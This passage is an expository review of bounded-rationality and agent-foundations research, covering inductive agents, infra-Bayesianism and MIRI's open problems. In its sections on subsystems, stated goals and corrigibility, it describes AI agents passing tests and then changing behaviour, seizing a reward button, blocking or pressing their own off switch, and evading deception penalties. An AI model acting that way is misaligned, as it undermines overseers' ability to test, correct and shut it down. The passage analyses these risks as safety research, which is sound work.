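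The agent also has to run the hypotheses, but it brings them in gradually, so it runs only finitely many in any round. If each hypothesis takes at most a fixed multiple of g(t) steps in round t, the agent can run in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q grows without limit but as slowly as the designer likes. The auction therefore adds little to the work of running the hypotheses, while the logical induction algorithm has to check an exponentially growing number of cases.

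No agent can avoid the extra factor entirely. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test a hypothesis that kept promising more than the agent expected.

The auction can take a very long time to act on a good hypothesis. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(t × i²) in round t. Hypothesis 1,000 could not bid 0.5 until a round whose number has more than 217,000 digits. If the designer divides by √t instead of t, the wait falls to about 60 billion rounds, but hypothesis 1 then receives about 2,000 over the first million rounds instead of 14.4, and it could waste that larger sum on false promises.

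### Why the agent needs promises

A simpler agent would follow whichever hypotheses had earned the most when it tried them, much as animals repeat actions that were followed by a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues show why this doesn't work. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 in half the rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in the other half. One policy always takes the larger number. Another takes the smaller number when both are above 0.5, and the larger one otherwise. If the agent happens to try the first policy only in rounds that offer 0.2 and 0.4, it earns 0.4 each time. If it tries the second only in rounds that offer 0.6 and 0.9, it earns 0.6 each time. The second policy then looks better, although it never earns more than the first would in the same round.

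Random testing would remove this bias, but it can also be removed without randomness by having each hypothesis promise a reward. A hypothesis that follows the first policy can promise 0.4 in the poor rounds and 0.9 in the rich ones. The rewards always match these promises, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, whichever rounds are used for the tests.

### Guaranteed and random-looking rewards

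The argument about the sure 0.5 works for any guaranteed payoff. If a fast program can find an option in each round that pays at least L_t, a BRIA's long-run average payoff is at least the average of L_t. A swindler therefore can't keep taking money from a BRIA that can safely walk away.

A BRIA can also handle a choice that is paradoxical for a logically omniscient agent. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this round, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. A BRIA gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the 0.5 in almost every round.

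Researchers who study repeated choices usually judge an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it got and the reward a better option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues think this measure can be misleading. In one of their examples, a predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always takes option 2 gets only 0.25 but has no regret. A bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) learns to take option 1, because a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.75 for that option is accurate.

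The theorem most relevant to digits of π concerns options whose payoffs follow from a computation but look random to the agent. An option looks random with mean μ if no rule that runs within the agent's time limit can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds in which the option pays more or less than μ on average. If such an option is always available, a BRIA earns at least μ per round in the long run. If the sure payment in the digit example fell to 0.05, a hypothesis that recommended the bet and promised 0.09 would gain about 0.01 per test. Its record would rise until the agent had to start taking the bet.

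The agent decides when to test a hypothesis, so the digits must look random to the agent itself, not just to its hypotheses, which have less time to compute. If the agent could foresee the digits, it could test the hypothesis only when the digit was not a 7, and so reject it unfairly. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, connect a similar notion of randomness to belief. They argue that computable probabilities are a good model of a realistic Bayesian reasoner. They limit agents only to what is computable, whereas Oesterheld's agents also have limited time.

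### Two such agents in a game

Suppose two bounded rational inductive agents (BRIAs) play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 0.7 and mutual defection 0.3, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.3, so each agent must earn at least that on average. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any mix of outcomes that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, there are two BRIAs whose play comes as close to that mix as desired. Some pairs of BRIAs therefore cooperate almost all the time in this game.

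The construction depends on when the agents test hypotheses. Suppose both estimate a reward of 0.6 and cooperate in 95% of rounds, without testing anything. In the other rounds, one agent tests an option while the other makes the choice that hurts the tester most. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 0.9, the agents test it only when the other player is also defecting. It earns 0.3 each time, so its record falls by 0.6 per test, and both agents can reject it. The hypothesis would have earned 1 in an ordinary round, but the agents never test it in one.

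BRIAs aim only at the present reward, so their cooperation doesn't depend on a threat of retaliation, unlike in Neyman's theorem about players with few internal states. But the two agents in the proof have to coordinate their test rounds, and the BRIA theorem doesn't show that agents built by different designers would come to cooperate. It also allows two BRIAs that defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest. It is an open question whether the agents' choices tend towards the equilibria game theorists usually predict.

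### Against the best program for a machine

Oesterheld and colleagues compare their standard with bounded optimality, which means choosing the best program for a given machine and mix of environments. In their view, the main difference is that bounded optimality moves the decision from the agent to its designer, while their theory is about an agent that learns to decide.

| | Bounded optimality | Bounded inductive rationality |
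|---|---|---|
| Problems | Environments with known probabilities | Any sequence of decision problems |
| Guarantee | Highest average score, counted from the start | Good average reward in the long run |
| Computer | One particular machine | No particular machine, only a limit on how running time grows |
| Search for good behavior | By the designer, in advance | By the agent, while it acts |
| What the score covers | The whole history | The reward in each round |

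In the digit bet, a designer who knows that the bet is worth 0.1 can install a program that always takes the sure payment and earns 500 in 1,000 rounds. The auction agent earns up to 7.5 less on average because of its tests. If the designer is wrong and the bet is really worth 0.8, the installed program still earns 0.5 per round, while the auction agent's average approaches 0.8, provided it has hypotheses that recommend the bet and promise just under 0.8. A designer who thought both cases possible would want a program that learns. Bounded optimality allows for such a program but has no general recipe for finding it, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues give a general recipe for building their agents.

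The recipe comes with a much weaker guarantee, because only the long run counts. An agent that takes the losing bet for a billion rounds before it starts the auction is still a BRIA. Savage's gambler, who bets on one digit once, gets no more help here than from a logical inductor. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, arguing that no theory could determine the best use of ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem or the right odds on an unproved conjecture. Bounded optimality does define the best use of ten hours on a particular machine, but only on average over a known mix of problems. Even Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic version requires a program to do well on every sufficiently large problem, not just on average over an endless sequence.

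The last row of the table matters for agents that can spend time now to save time later. A bounded-optimal program will do this when doing so is worthwhile. The BRIA criterion gives the agent no credit for it, because a hypothesis gets no reward for benefits its advice produces in later rounds.

Bounded optimality also handles the option that pays 1 only if the agent doesn't take it. A program that takes the sure payment scores 0.5 and one that takes the other option scores 0, so the program that takes the sure payment is better. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that the designer may face the same paradox, for instance if the environment depends on a prediction of which program the designer will choose.

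### Kosoy's agents and the speed of learning

Neither logical induction nor the theory of BRIAs determines how long an agent needs to become good at anything. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, criticized the theory of logical inductors for not estimating how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy studies bounded agents using learning theory, which is largely about such estimates.

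*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI and lists AIXI's unlimited computation as the first problem to solve. Allowing AIXI to consider only environments that a fast program can simulate typically makes it computable but still intractable. Efficient methods exist for environments with few states, but they assume the agent can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard. Environments with few states are also too simple to describe the real world.

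In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained that a bounded agent needs more computing power than any one of its hypotheses, because it has to work with all of them, so it is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". BRIAs are slower than their hypotheses for the same reason. A world that contains another agent of the same kind is therefore also too complex to be one of the hypotheses, but most guarantees in learning theory assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

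Kosoy's answer, which she developed with Alexander Appel, is infra-Bayesianism. Its hypotheses can describe the world incompletely. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions, any of which might apply, and the agent takes the action with the best worst case. Suppose a hypothesis allows one action an average reward anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 and another anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. The agent takes the second because its average reward is at least 0.5. In the paradoxical example, a hypothesis can allow the second option any reward between 0 and 1. Its worst case is 0, so the agent takes the sure 0.5 without having to predict itself.

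The agent still has to learn which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study this as a game of T rounds. An adversary secretly picks one of the hypotheses. In each round the agent acts, the adversary picks any distribution that the hypothesis allows for that action, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The agent's regret is T times the best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis, minus what the agent earned. If that reward is 0.5 and the agent earns 490 in 1,000 rounds, its regret is 10. This regret is easier to keep low than the usual kind, because an agent that earns 0.5 per round has none even if a lenient adversary made more reward available.

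They prove results for linear rewards and hypotheses that consist of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. Their first algorithm repeats the same action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce the noise. It keeps a set of outcomes that it considers possible, and expands the set when an average falls outside it. It then picks the action with the best worst case within the set. With blocks of about T^(2/3) rounds, its regret over T rounds also grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 over a million rounds if constants are ignored. A better algorithm runs in polynomial time and reduces this to about √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds. No algorithm can improve on that except by constant and logarithmic factors.

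This gives both a rate of learning and a limit on computation, which the theory of BRIAs doesn't combine, but it applies only to a narrow class of problems. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so an efficient method for much richer environments will need some other restriction. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, had already derived regret bounds for a wider range of decisions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with standard reinforcement learning. Another branch deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) develops a formal version of the view that something exists if the universe runs a particular computation.

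To handle uncertainty about computations, Kosoy proposes what she calls a metacognitive agent. It can run any program for a while, observe the output as it observes the rest of the world, and learn about computations from these experiments. Kosoy contrasts this with logical induction, which has guarantees about beliefs but not about achieving goals, and learns from theorems that arrive in a fixed order. Her agent would instead choose which programs to run. It would also use what it learned to improve its own learning, and she hopes it could do all this with a realistic amount of computing.

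So far this is a research plan without a main theorem. One of its starting points is a result about finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton if it can run the machine on inputs of its choice and get a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. The number of runs and guesses it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. An agent that predicts the outputs of programs gets such counterexamples without asking, because each wrong prediction is one.

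## Which of the alignment theorists' questions the older work answers

Kosoy's metacognitive agent would have to choose its own computations, as Russell and Wefald's game programs did decades earlier. The older work has less to offer on some of the other problems that safety researchers raise. It sometimes solves the problem, sometimes replaces it with an easier one, and sometimes gives a result that holds only if somebody has already dealt with the problem.

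Most of the problems come from two documents. MIRI published one of them, its research agenda, in December 2014. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), six supporting papers deal with decision theory, logical uncertainty, realistic models of the world, trust in smarter successors, learning what people value, and corrigibility, which means willingness to accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, looked for problems that few people were studying and that ordinary AI research might not solve. (MIRI changed the agenda's title in 2016 to distinguish it from a newer one.)

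The other document, *Embedded Agency* (2019) by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares two agents. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, can hold every possible version of it in his mind, and never has to think about his own thinking. Emmy acts in the real world. She is part of it and smaller than it, and she can change herself because she is made of the same material as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the best existing theories of rationality describe Alexei, and they want one that describes Emmy.

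### When to stop thinking

An agent with limited time must choose whether to act now or compute further, and if it computes, what to compute. None of the six papers on MIRI's list is about this choice. Demski and Garrabrant come closest when they describe an agent with several models of the world, some rough and quick, others accurate and slow. It has to use the rough ones most of the time, so it must decide when to switch.

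Russell and Wefald's formula for the value of a computation applies to this case. Suppose a courier's rough map puts route A at 30 minutes and route B at 33. A detailed traffic model takes one minute to run and is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate for B by 6 minutes. If B drops to 27, the courier saves 3 minutes, so the model saves 1.5 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes to run. If B had started at 35, the average saving would be only half a minute, and the courier should set off on route A at once.

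The formula determines the right choice, but finding that choice can be intractable, and the courier needs to know how much such models usually change an estimate. Safety researchers have not improved on the formula. A logical inductor doesn't choose what to think about, and Kosoy's agent is still only planned.

Russell and Wefald's formula does assume that both models assign value to the same things. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent whose goal is to produce diamond, which its designers have defined by an arrangement of atoms. If the agent's best model describes the world in terms of quantum physics, the agent has to work out what counts as an atom in that model before it can compare the two models' estimates. The formula doesn't help with this step.

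### What to believe about unfinished computations

Soares and Fallenstein ask how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories, meaning theories that prove or refute every sentence. They also ask what probabilities the reasoner should start from.

The older proposals mostly answer different questions from the ones the alignment theorists ask. Good, Hacking and Gaifman explained how a reasonable person can be uncertain about a mathematical fact, but their rules allow almost any degree of uncertainty. Halpern and Pass took the probabilities as given.

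Demski and Garrabrant explain why a reasoner fails if it spreads probability over many candidate theories and drops each one when it finds a contradiction. No computable distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so none of the reasoner's candidates is correct. For example, suppose the candidates have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the odd-numbered ones make a sentence true, the even-numbered ones make it false, and the reasoner refutes them in order. The sentence's probability starts at ⅔, falls to ⅓ after one refutation, returns to ⅔ after two, and keeps switching forever.

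A logical inductor's probabilities can't swing back and forth forever, because a trader would profit from every swing. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore improved on the older work, though their guarantee holds only in the long run. Russell and Wefald's method is more useful for a computation that resembles many earlier ones, because a program can immediately look up how much similar computations changed its estimates.

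### How to model a world larger than oneself

Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction in 1964, and AIXI extends it to choosing actions. Like Alexei, Solomonoff's predictor is separate from what it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein ask what the problem becomes when the environment contains the agent and computes it. They want to know which environments could contain a given agent, how the agent should weigh them, and how to score its performance.

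An agent smaller than its world probably has no hypothesis that is exactly true. A Bayesian reasoner can still predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, even if all its hypotheses are false. If it gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1/1,000, its total log loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many predictions it makes.

A Bayesian reasoner's beliefs can behave badly when the truth is not among its hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A lead of ten heads is common after 100 flips, and it turns even odds into 58 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis. Later tails will reverse the odds, and the odds will keep swinging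 forever. According to Demski and Garrabrant, existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

The difficulty is worse when the world contains other agents. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to predict the other by simulating them, neither simulation ever finishes. Game theorists avoid this by looking for an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, but they leave open how a player would learn the other's strategy.

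The results on finite automata, such as Neyman's theorem, do deal with small players. Suppose two machines play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in the game between two BRIAs. One has two states and cooperates until its opponent defects. The other is larger, can count, and defects only in round 100. The small machine earns 99 × 0.7 = 69.3 and the large one earns 69.3 + 1 = 70.3, while two players who always defect earn 100 × 0.3 = 30 each. The small machine does well even though it is too small to model its opponent. But it holds no beliefs and doesn't choose its strategy. The theorist, who can see both machines, does the reasoning, so the result shows which small agents do well together, not what a small agent should believe.

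Bounded optimality also puts the reasoning outside the agent. The "five-and-ten problem" shows why this matters. An agent that wants money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings $0, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time, this agent takes the $5 instead of the $10. If it found a proof of the claim "if I take the $10, I get $0," it would take the $5. The claim would then be true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. So a proof of the claim would make it true. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system of axioms that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself, so the agent finds the proof.

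A theorist can fix the problem by substituting a better agent. Demski and Garrabrant object that this already divides the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, and that most of the difficulty lies in making that division. They make a similar complaint about Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 theory, in which an imaginary designer of unlimited intelligence chooses an agent from outside the universe. The complaint also applies to Russell and Subramanian, but less strongly, because an engineer is outside the program she is choosing, while an agent that has to choose its own actions is not outside its own.

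Safety researchers have done better at modeling a world that contains the agent, but mainly for agents with unlimited computing power. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs with access to the same device. It answers at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction, so agents that use it can model others as complex as themselves.

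*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. The analysis assumes the worst case for the actions because useful guarantees about them are hard to find. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that models the whole universe, including itself, and estimates the consequences of an action by supposing it has taken that action. The agent must stay slightly uncertain about what it will do, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined.

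### When to trust a more capable successor

A parent agent can't check a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can reason reliably about one more intelligent than itself. They call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard such minds would be to predict. People do something similar when they plan a drive through an unfamiliar city. They choose the route and trust themselves to handle each turn of the wheel as it comes.

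A logically omniscient agent doesn't have this problem, since it already knows what its successor will do. Economists who study delegation usually assume the employer can predict how the employee will respond to a contract. Russell and Subramanian came closer to the question when they remarked that a learning agent may have to rewrite itself as it goes out of date.

In the older theory, a designer can score a program that rewrites itself like any other. Suppose a program earns 0.5 per round for 1,000 rounds. It could instead use the first 100 rounds, earning nothing, to write a replacement with a 95% chance of earning 0.8 per round and a 5% chance of earning nothing. Rewriting has an expected value of 900 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 684, compared with 500 for not rewriting, so the better program rewrites itself. But the designer supplies the 95%. Vingean reflection concerns how the program itself could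 arrive at such a figure, which the older theory does not explain.

Soares and Fallenstein think an agent might want something close to mathematical proof before taking a step as risky as building a smarter successor. Suppose an agent takes a step only if it can prove the step safe, and considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. This requires the general principle that anything provable from their shared axioms is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this principle would also prove every sentence, including false ones. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could then approve only a still weaker one.

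An agent can also fail by trusting its successors without a reason. In the procrastination paradox, an agent gets a reward if it ever presses a button, no matter which day. Each day it can trust its future self to press the button the next day, so it never does.

Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that the results on Vingean reflection covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. This is probably partly because a satisficer only has to prove that its successor's steps will reach the threshold, whereas a maximizer would have to prove that no better step exists, including steps that only the successor could think of. A quantilizer has no particular reason to build another quantilizer, so its limit on harm may not carry over to its first successor.

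Another approach, updateless decision theory, has the agent choose in advance how to respond to everything it might observe, so that its later self only carries out the plan. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, the agent must compare 4¹⁰ plans, about a million, instead of 4 actions. The earlier, less capable self would have to do most of the computation.

Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on self-trust is the best result so far, because it uses probabilities and so avoids Löb's theorem. But it covers only later beliefs of the same inductor, so it gives no reason to trust a successor with a different design or one whose goals might have changed.

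### Keeping an agent's parts from working at cross purposes

An agent often solves a problem by dividing it up. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and sets up a part of itself that only tries to make money. That part might propose plans that look profitable but would destroy the world. Such a part can also arise without anyone setting it up deliberately. A search through enough programs may find one that searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal needs to match the original one only in the cases the search tested. For example, a search for a good pizza maker could turn up a program that aims at kneading dough. The question is how an agent can use such searches without filling itself with parts that work against it.

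The main older result on systems with several parts is Zilberstein and Russell's method for dividing time among them. It assumes that the designer knows how each part's output improves with time, that more time never makes the output worse, and that no part has a goal of its own. By contrast, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent for which more computing can do harm. One part forms beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first part may become easier than doing well.

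Under bounded optimality, a program whose parts do harm by fighting each other gets a lower score by definition. But Russell and Subramanian expected learning to find the programs, and a learning method can score them only on the cases it tries. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with a search for a program that always outputs 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe and nobody can understand the code. Some programs output 1 for a very long time before they output 0. To be certain about a program of a given length, a tester would have to wait as long as the longest such delay among all programs of that length, which grows faster than any computable function. A closely related number, the most steps a simple five-state Turing machine can run before it halts, is 47,176,870, and the number for six states is too large to write out.

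Testing can still support a high probability if the tests resemble later use. But a program that can distinguish tests from later use could pass every test and then change its behavior. The BRIA auction protects against one kind of bad part, because a hypothesis that promises more reward than it delivers runs out of money. But the theory limits every reward to between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis that kept its promises for a thousand rounds and then recommended a disaster would lose the agent at most 1, however bad the disaster. Safety researchers have described the danger of such changes in behavior much better than their predecessors, but they have no general way to prevent them.

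### When the stated goal is wrong

In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the designer supplies the utility function, and the theory has no way to handle a mistake in it. Statisticians have dealt with a mild version of this problem, in which the stated goal equals the true goal plus random noise. The option with the highest score then tends to be one whose score the noise has raised, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

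Demski and Garrabrant give an example of a scoring error that a Bayesian can almost completely correct. True values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is off by exactly 10, up or down with equal probability. Suppose option A scores 9.5 and option B scores −8.4. A's true value is either −0.5 or 19.5, and 19.5 is so improbable that the value is almost certainly −0.5. By the same reasoning, B's is almost certainly 1.6, so B is the better option even though its score is almost 18 points lower.

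The Bayesian repair works only if one knows what true values usually look like. It can fail when a powerful search finds options unlike any people have seen. A score may also go with what people want without causing it, as umbrellas go with rain, or somebody may manipulate the score. These are all forms of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Taylor's quantilizer goes beyond the older work because it limits the expected harm without requiring anyone to know where the score is wrong, though its designers must supply a distribution of actions they trust.

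An agent that learns from rewards has a reason to act against its designers. If people reward it by pressing a button, it does best by taking control of the button. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that uses its current estimate of what is valuable to judge each plan. A plan to take over the button scores badly because the agent doesn't value the button itself. Demski and Garrabrant note that this removes the problem, which many other strategies had failed to do, but someone still has to specify what the agent values. If its goal is to satisfy human preferences, it might give people a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

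Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that reason as if they are unfinished and may be dangerously flawed, and so let people correct them. Their test case is an agent with an off switch. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from finishing its work. If it gets 4 for being switched off, it gains by keeping people away from the switch. If its designers raise this to 12, it gains by pressing the switch itself. At exactly 10 it does neither, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Penalties for deception have a similar weakness, because the agent gains by finding deceptions that the designers' definition misses. In 2014 nobody had a formal account of the reasoning they wanted, and corrigibility was still on Demski and Garrabrant's list of open problems in 2019.

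### Inferring the values of people who reason imperfectly

One way to avoid stating a goal is to let the machine learn it from people. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a successor can learn the goals of an agent that is inconsistent and less intelligent than the successor. They compare this to helping a toddler, who may seem to want almost anything if asked the right way.

A machine that assumes people are perfectly rational will learn the wrong values. Suppose a chess player walks into a trap and loses her queen. Before the game, the machine thought there was a 5% chance that she wanted to lose, perhaps to please a child. If it assumes she sees every trap, she can't have done this while trying to win, so it becomes certain that she wanted to lose. Now suppose it knows that players like her miss such traps 30% of the time when they want to win, and walk into them 60% of the time when they want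 to lose. The probability that she wanted to lose is then

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.10.

The tradition that Simon started has the most to offer on the question about values, because its goal is to describe the procedures people actually use. This turns the question into one about how people think.

But behavior alone can't separate what a person values from how reliably they choose it. A common model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is its utility and β is how reliably the person picks better options. Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. This fits someone with β = 2 who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0. It fits equally well someone with β = 1 who values tea at 2, or someone with β = −2 who values tea at −1 and reliably picks what she likes less. The formula depends only on β times U, so watching more choices between tea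 and coffee can't show which description is right. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general point in 2017.

Independent evidence about how people think would help. The anchoring experiments of Lieder and colleagues provided some, but the researchers already knew their subjects' goal, which was to earn money by giving accurate estimates. A machine built to learn people's values has to infer their goals. It would need a model of human reasoning that holds for decisions where nobody knows the goal, and neither group of researchers has one.

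| Question | Strongest older result | What the result does | Does safety work do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should an agent stop thinking? | Russell and Wefald's value of computation | Solves it, given the odds of each result | No |
| What should it believe about unfinished computations? | Good's evolving probabilities and Gaifman's limited consistency | Reframes it | Yes, in the long run |
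| How can it model a world larger than itself? | The Bayesian limit on prediction errors, and results on finite automata | Solves part of it and leaves the rest to an outside observer | Partly, mostly with unlimited computing |
| When should it trust a more capable successor? | Scores for programs that rewrite themselves | Assumes it away | Partly, for satisficers and for an inductor's own later beliefs |
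| How can it keep its parts from working at cross purposes? | Zilberstein and Russell's division of time | Assumes it away | It states the problem but doesn't solve it |
| What if the stated goal is wrong? | The Bayesian correction for noisy scores | Solves it for random noise only | Partly, with quantilizers |
| How can it infer the values of imperfect reasoners? | Models of how people really think | Reframes it | Not yet |

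### Starting from the ideal or from the limits

Safety researchers disagree about how to approach such questions. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the belief that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation. Biologists find fitness indispensable, but there is no simple formula for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was probably closer to fitness, which made him skeptical of agent foundations.

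Demski denied that agent foundations is about the limit of perfect rationality. He pointed out that the problem of logical uncertainty exists only because agents have limited computing power, and that logical induction treats rationality as a way of improving over time. He said the field inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and has been trying to break it down and fit it into the physical world. He admitted that reflective oracles still need infinite computing power and logical induction an enormous amount. He said this is more or less because researchers start from idealized rationality and try to make it more realistic, though he called that description a bit fake.

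Ngo liked the point that embedded agency is about limits, but he doubted the method. He argued that if the starting point is incoherent, making it more realistic won't help much, and that if AIXI isn't useful to study, AIXItl probably isn't either. AIXItl is Marcus Hutter's computable version of AIXI. On each turn, it runs every program up to length l for at most t steps, considers only those proven never to overestimate their future reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. This takes roughly t × 2^l steps, so with programs of up to 100 bits and 1,000 steps each, a single turn would take more than 10³³ steps.

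Demski thought AIXItl forced an uncomputable idea into a computable form, but he defended the starting point, since people already use probabilities and expected values to handle gambles and analyze data. He preferred logical induction as an example because making it computable required solving new problems. The BRIA auction partly supports him. Like AIXItl, it follows the program that promises the most, but it replaces AIXItl's proofs with tests, which make its running time manageable.

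Soares and Fallenstein had defended the same order of work with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could search the tree of possible moves. A complete search is impossible in practice, but Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess method without understanding the tree. Russell and Subramanian had used the same search to warn about a design that is right in principle but never scores a point.

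Both uses of the example are fair. Russell's Othello program MGSS2 estimated the value of a move from the opponent's best replies, as Shannon's ideal player would, but it chose which replies to examine using a theory that the ideal player does not need. Demski and Garrabrant conceded part of Ngo's case when they wrote that embedded agents have to solve problems different in kind from those that AIXI solves approximately.

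Demski also thought that the analogy with fitness weakened the case for a theory of rationality less than Ngo supposed. He was inclined to agree that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but biologists have built useful theories on fitness, such as one that explains why animals help their relatives. Another participant replied that a researcher who wants to understand antidepressants should study animals that have taken them, not reproductive fitness. On this view, safety researchers would learn more from existing AI systems than from a theory of rational agents.

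Ngo has since changed his mind. In a 2025 comment on Alex Altair's forum post *agent foundations not really math not really science*, he wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to realism about rationality. He thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind concerns whether a simple theory of intelligent agency exists. Someone could accept that one does and still prefer to begin with limited agents.

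Another critic of the post argued that a theory of agency should apply to people and to current AI models, on which researchers can easily run experiments. Altair replied that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, and that he intends to apply the theory eventually. After more than three years, he didn't yet have a theory to test.

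## Whether the older work was neglected

Earlier researchers had solved, partly solved or at least described several of the problems that safety researchers took up, and some of the best-known safety papers don't mention this work. That alone doesn't show harmful neglect. A missing citation may have made no difference to the paper. Researchers may also know an older theory without using it or, most seriously, miss an existing answer to their own question.

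### The reviewer who named Russell and Horvitz

While considering a grant to MIRI in 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked experts to assess some of MIRI's papers. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outside experts and four by the foundation's own technical advisers. One outside reviewer, who was working on how to make good decisions under computational constraints, wrote that such work "goes back to Russell and Horvitz in computer science". None of the nine mentioned bounded optimality or metareasoning by name.

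The reviewer was asking who else pursued similar research, not accusing MIRI of anything. The answer was that nobody was doing anything quite like the paper, whose aim was different and, to this reviewer, less interesting.

The paper was *Inductive Coherence* (2016), a forerunner of logical induction by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares. It describes a program that takes a sentence and a number n and returns a probability, which approaches a limit as n grows. The reviewer pointed out that the running time is doubly exponential in n. If that means 2^(2ⁿ) steps, the program needs about 4 billion steps for n = 5, and for n = 10 the number of steps has 309 digits. Anyone who needed an answer quickly would have to use a small n, and the reviewer suspected that no program could determine how close the resulting probability was to the limit.

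Horvitz would probably have made the same complaints, since he wanted to know what a program should do when its time runs out. So the reviewer mainly objected that MIRI had left out the question that made the older work useful. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that the difference was deliberate, because MIRI expected to achieve more by working on questions that don't suit the established methods and subfields of computer science. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda, originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, already reflected this policy in a section on choosing topics that are "Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused".

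This policy helps explain why the agenda leaves out the choice of computations, which already had a formula and a literature. The risk is that someone looking for uncrowded topics may mistake a topic that has already been dealt with for one that nobody has worked on. Before the reviews came in, Soares gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would rate *Inductive Coherence* as bad, probably because of a pet peeve such as "didn't cite the right related work".

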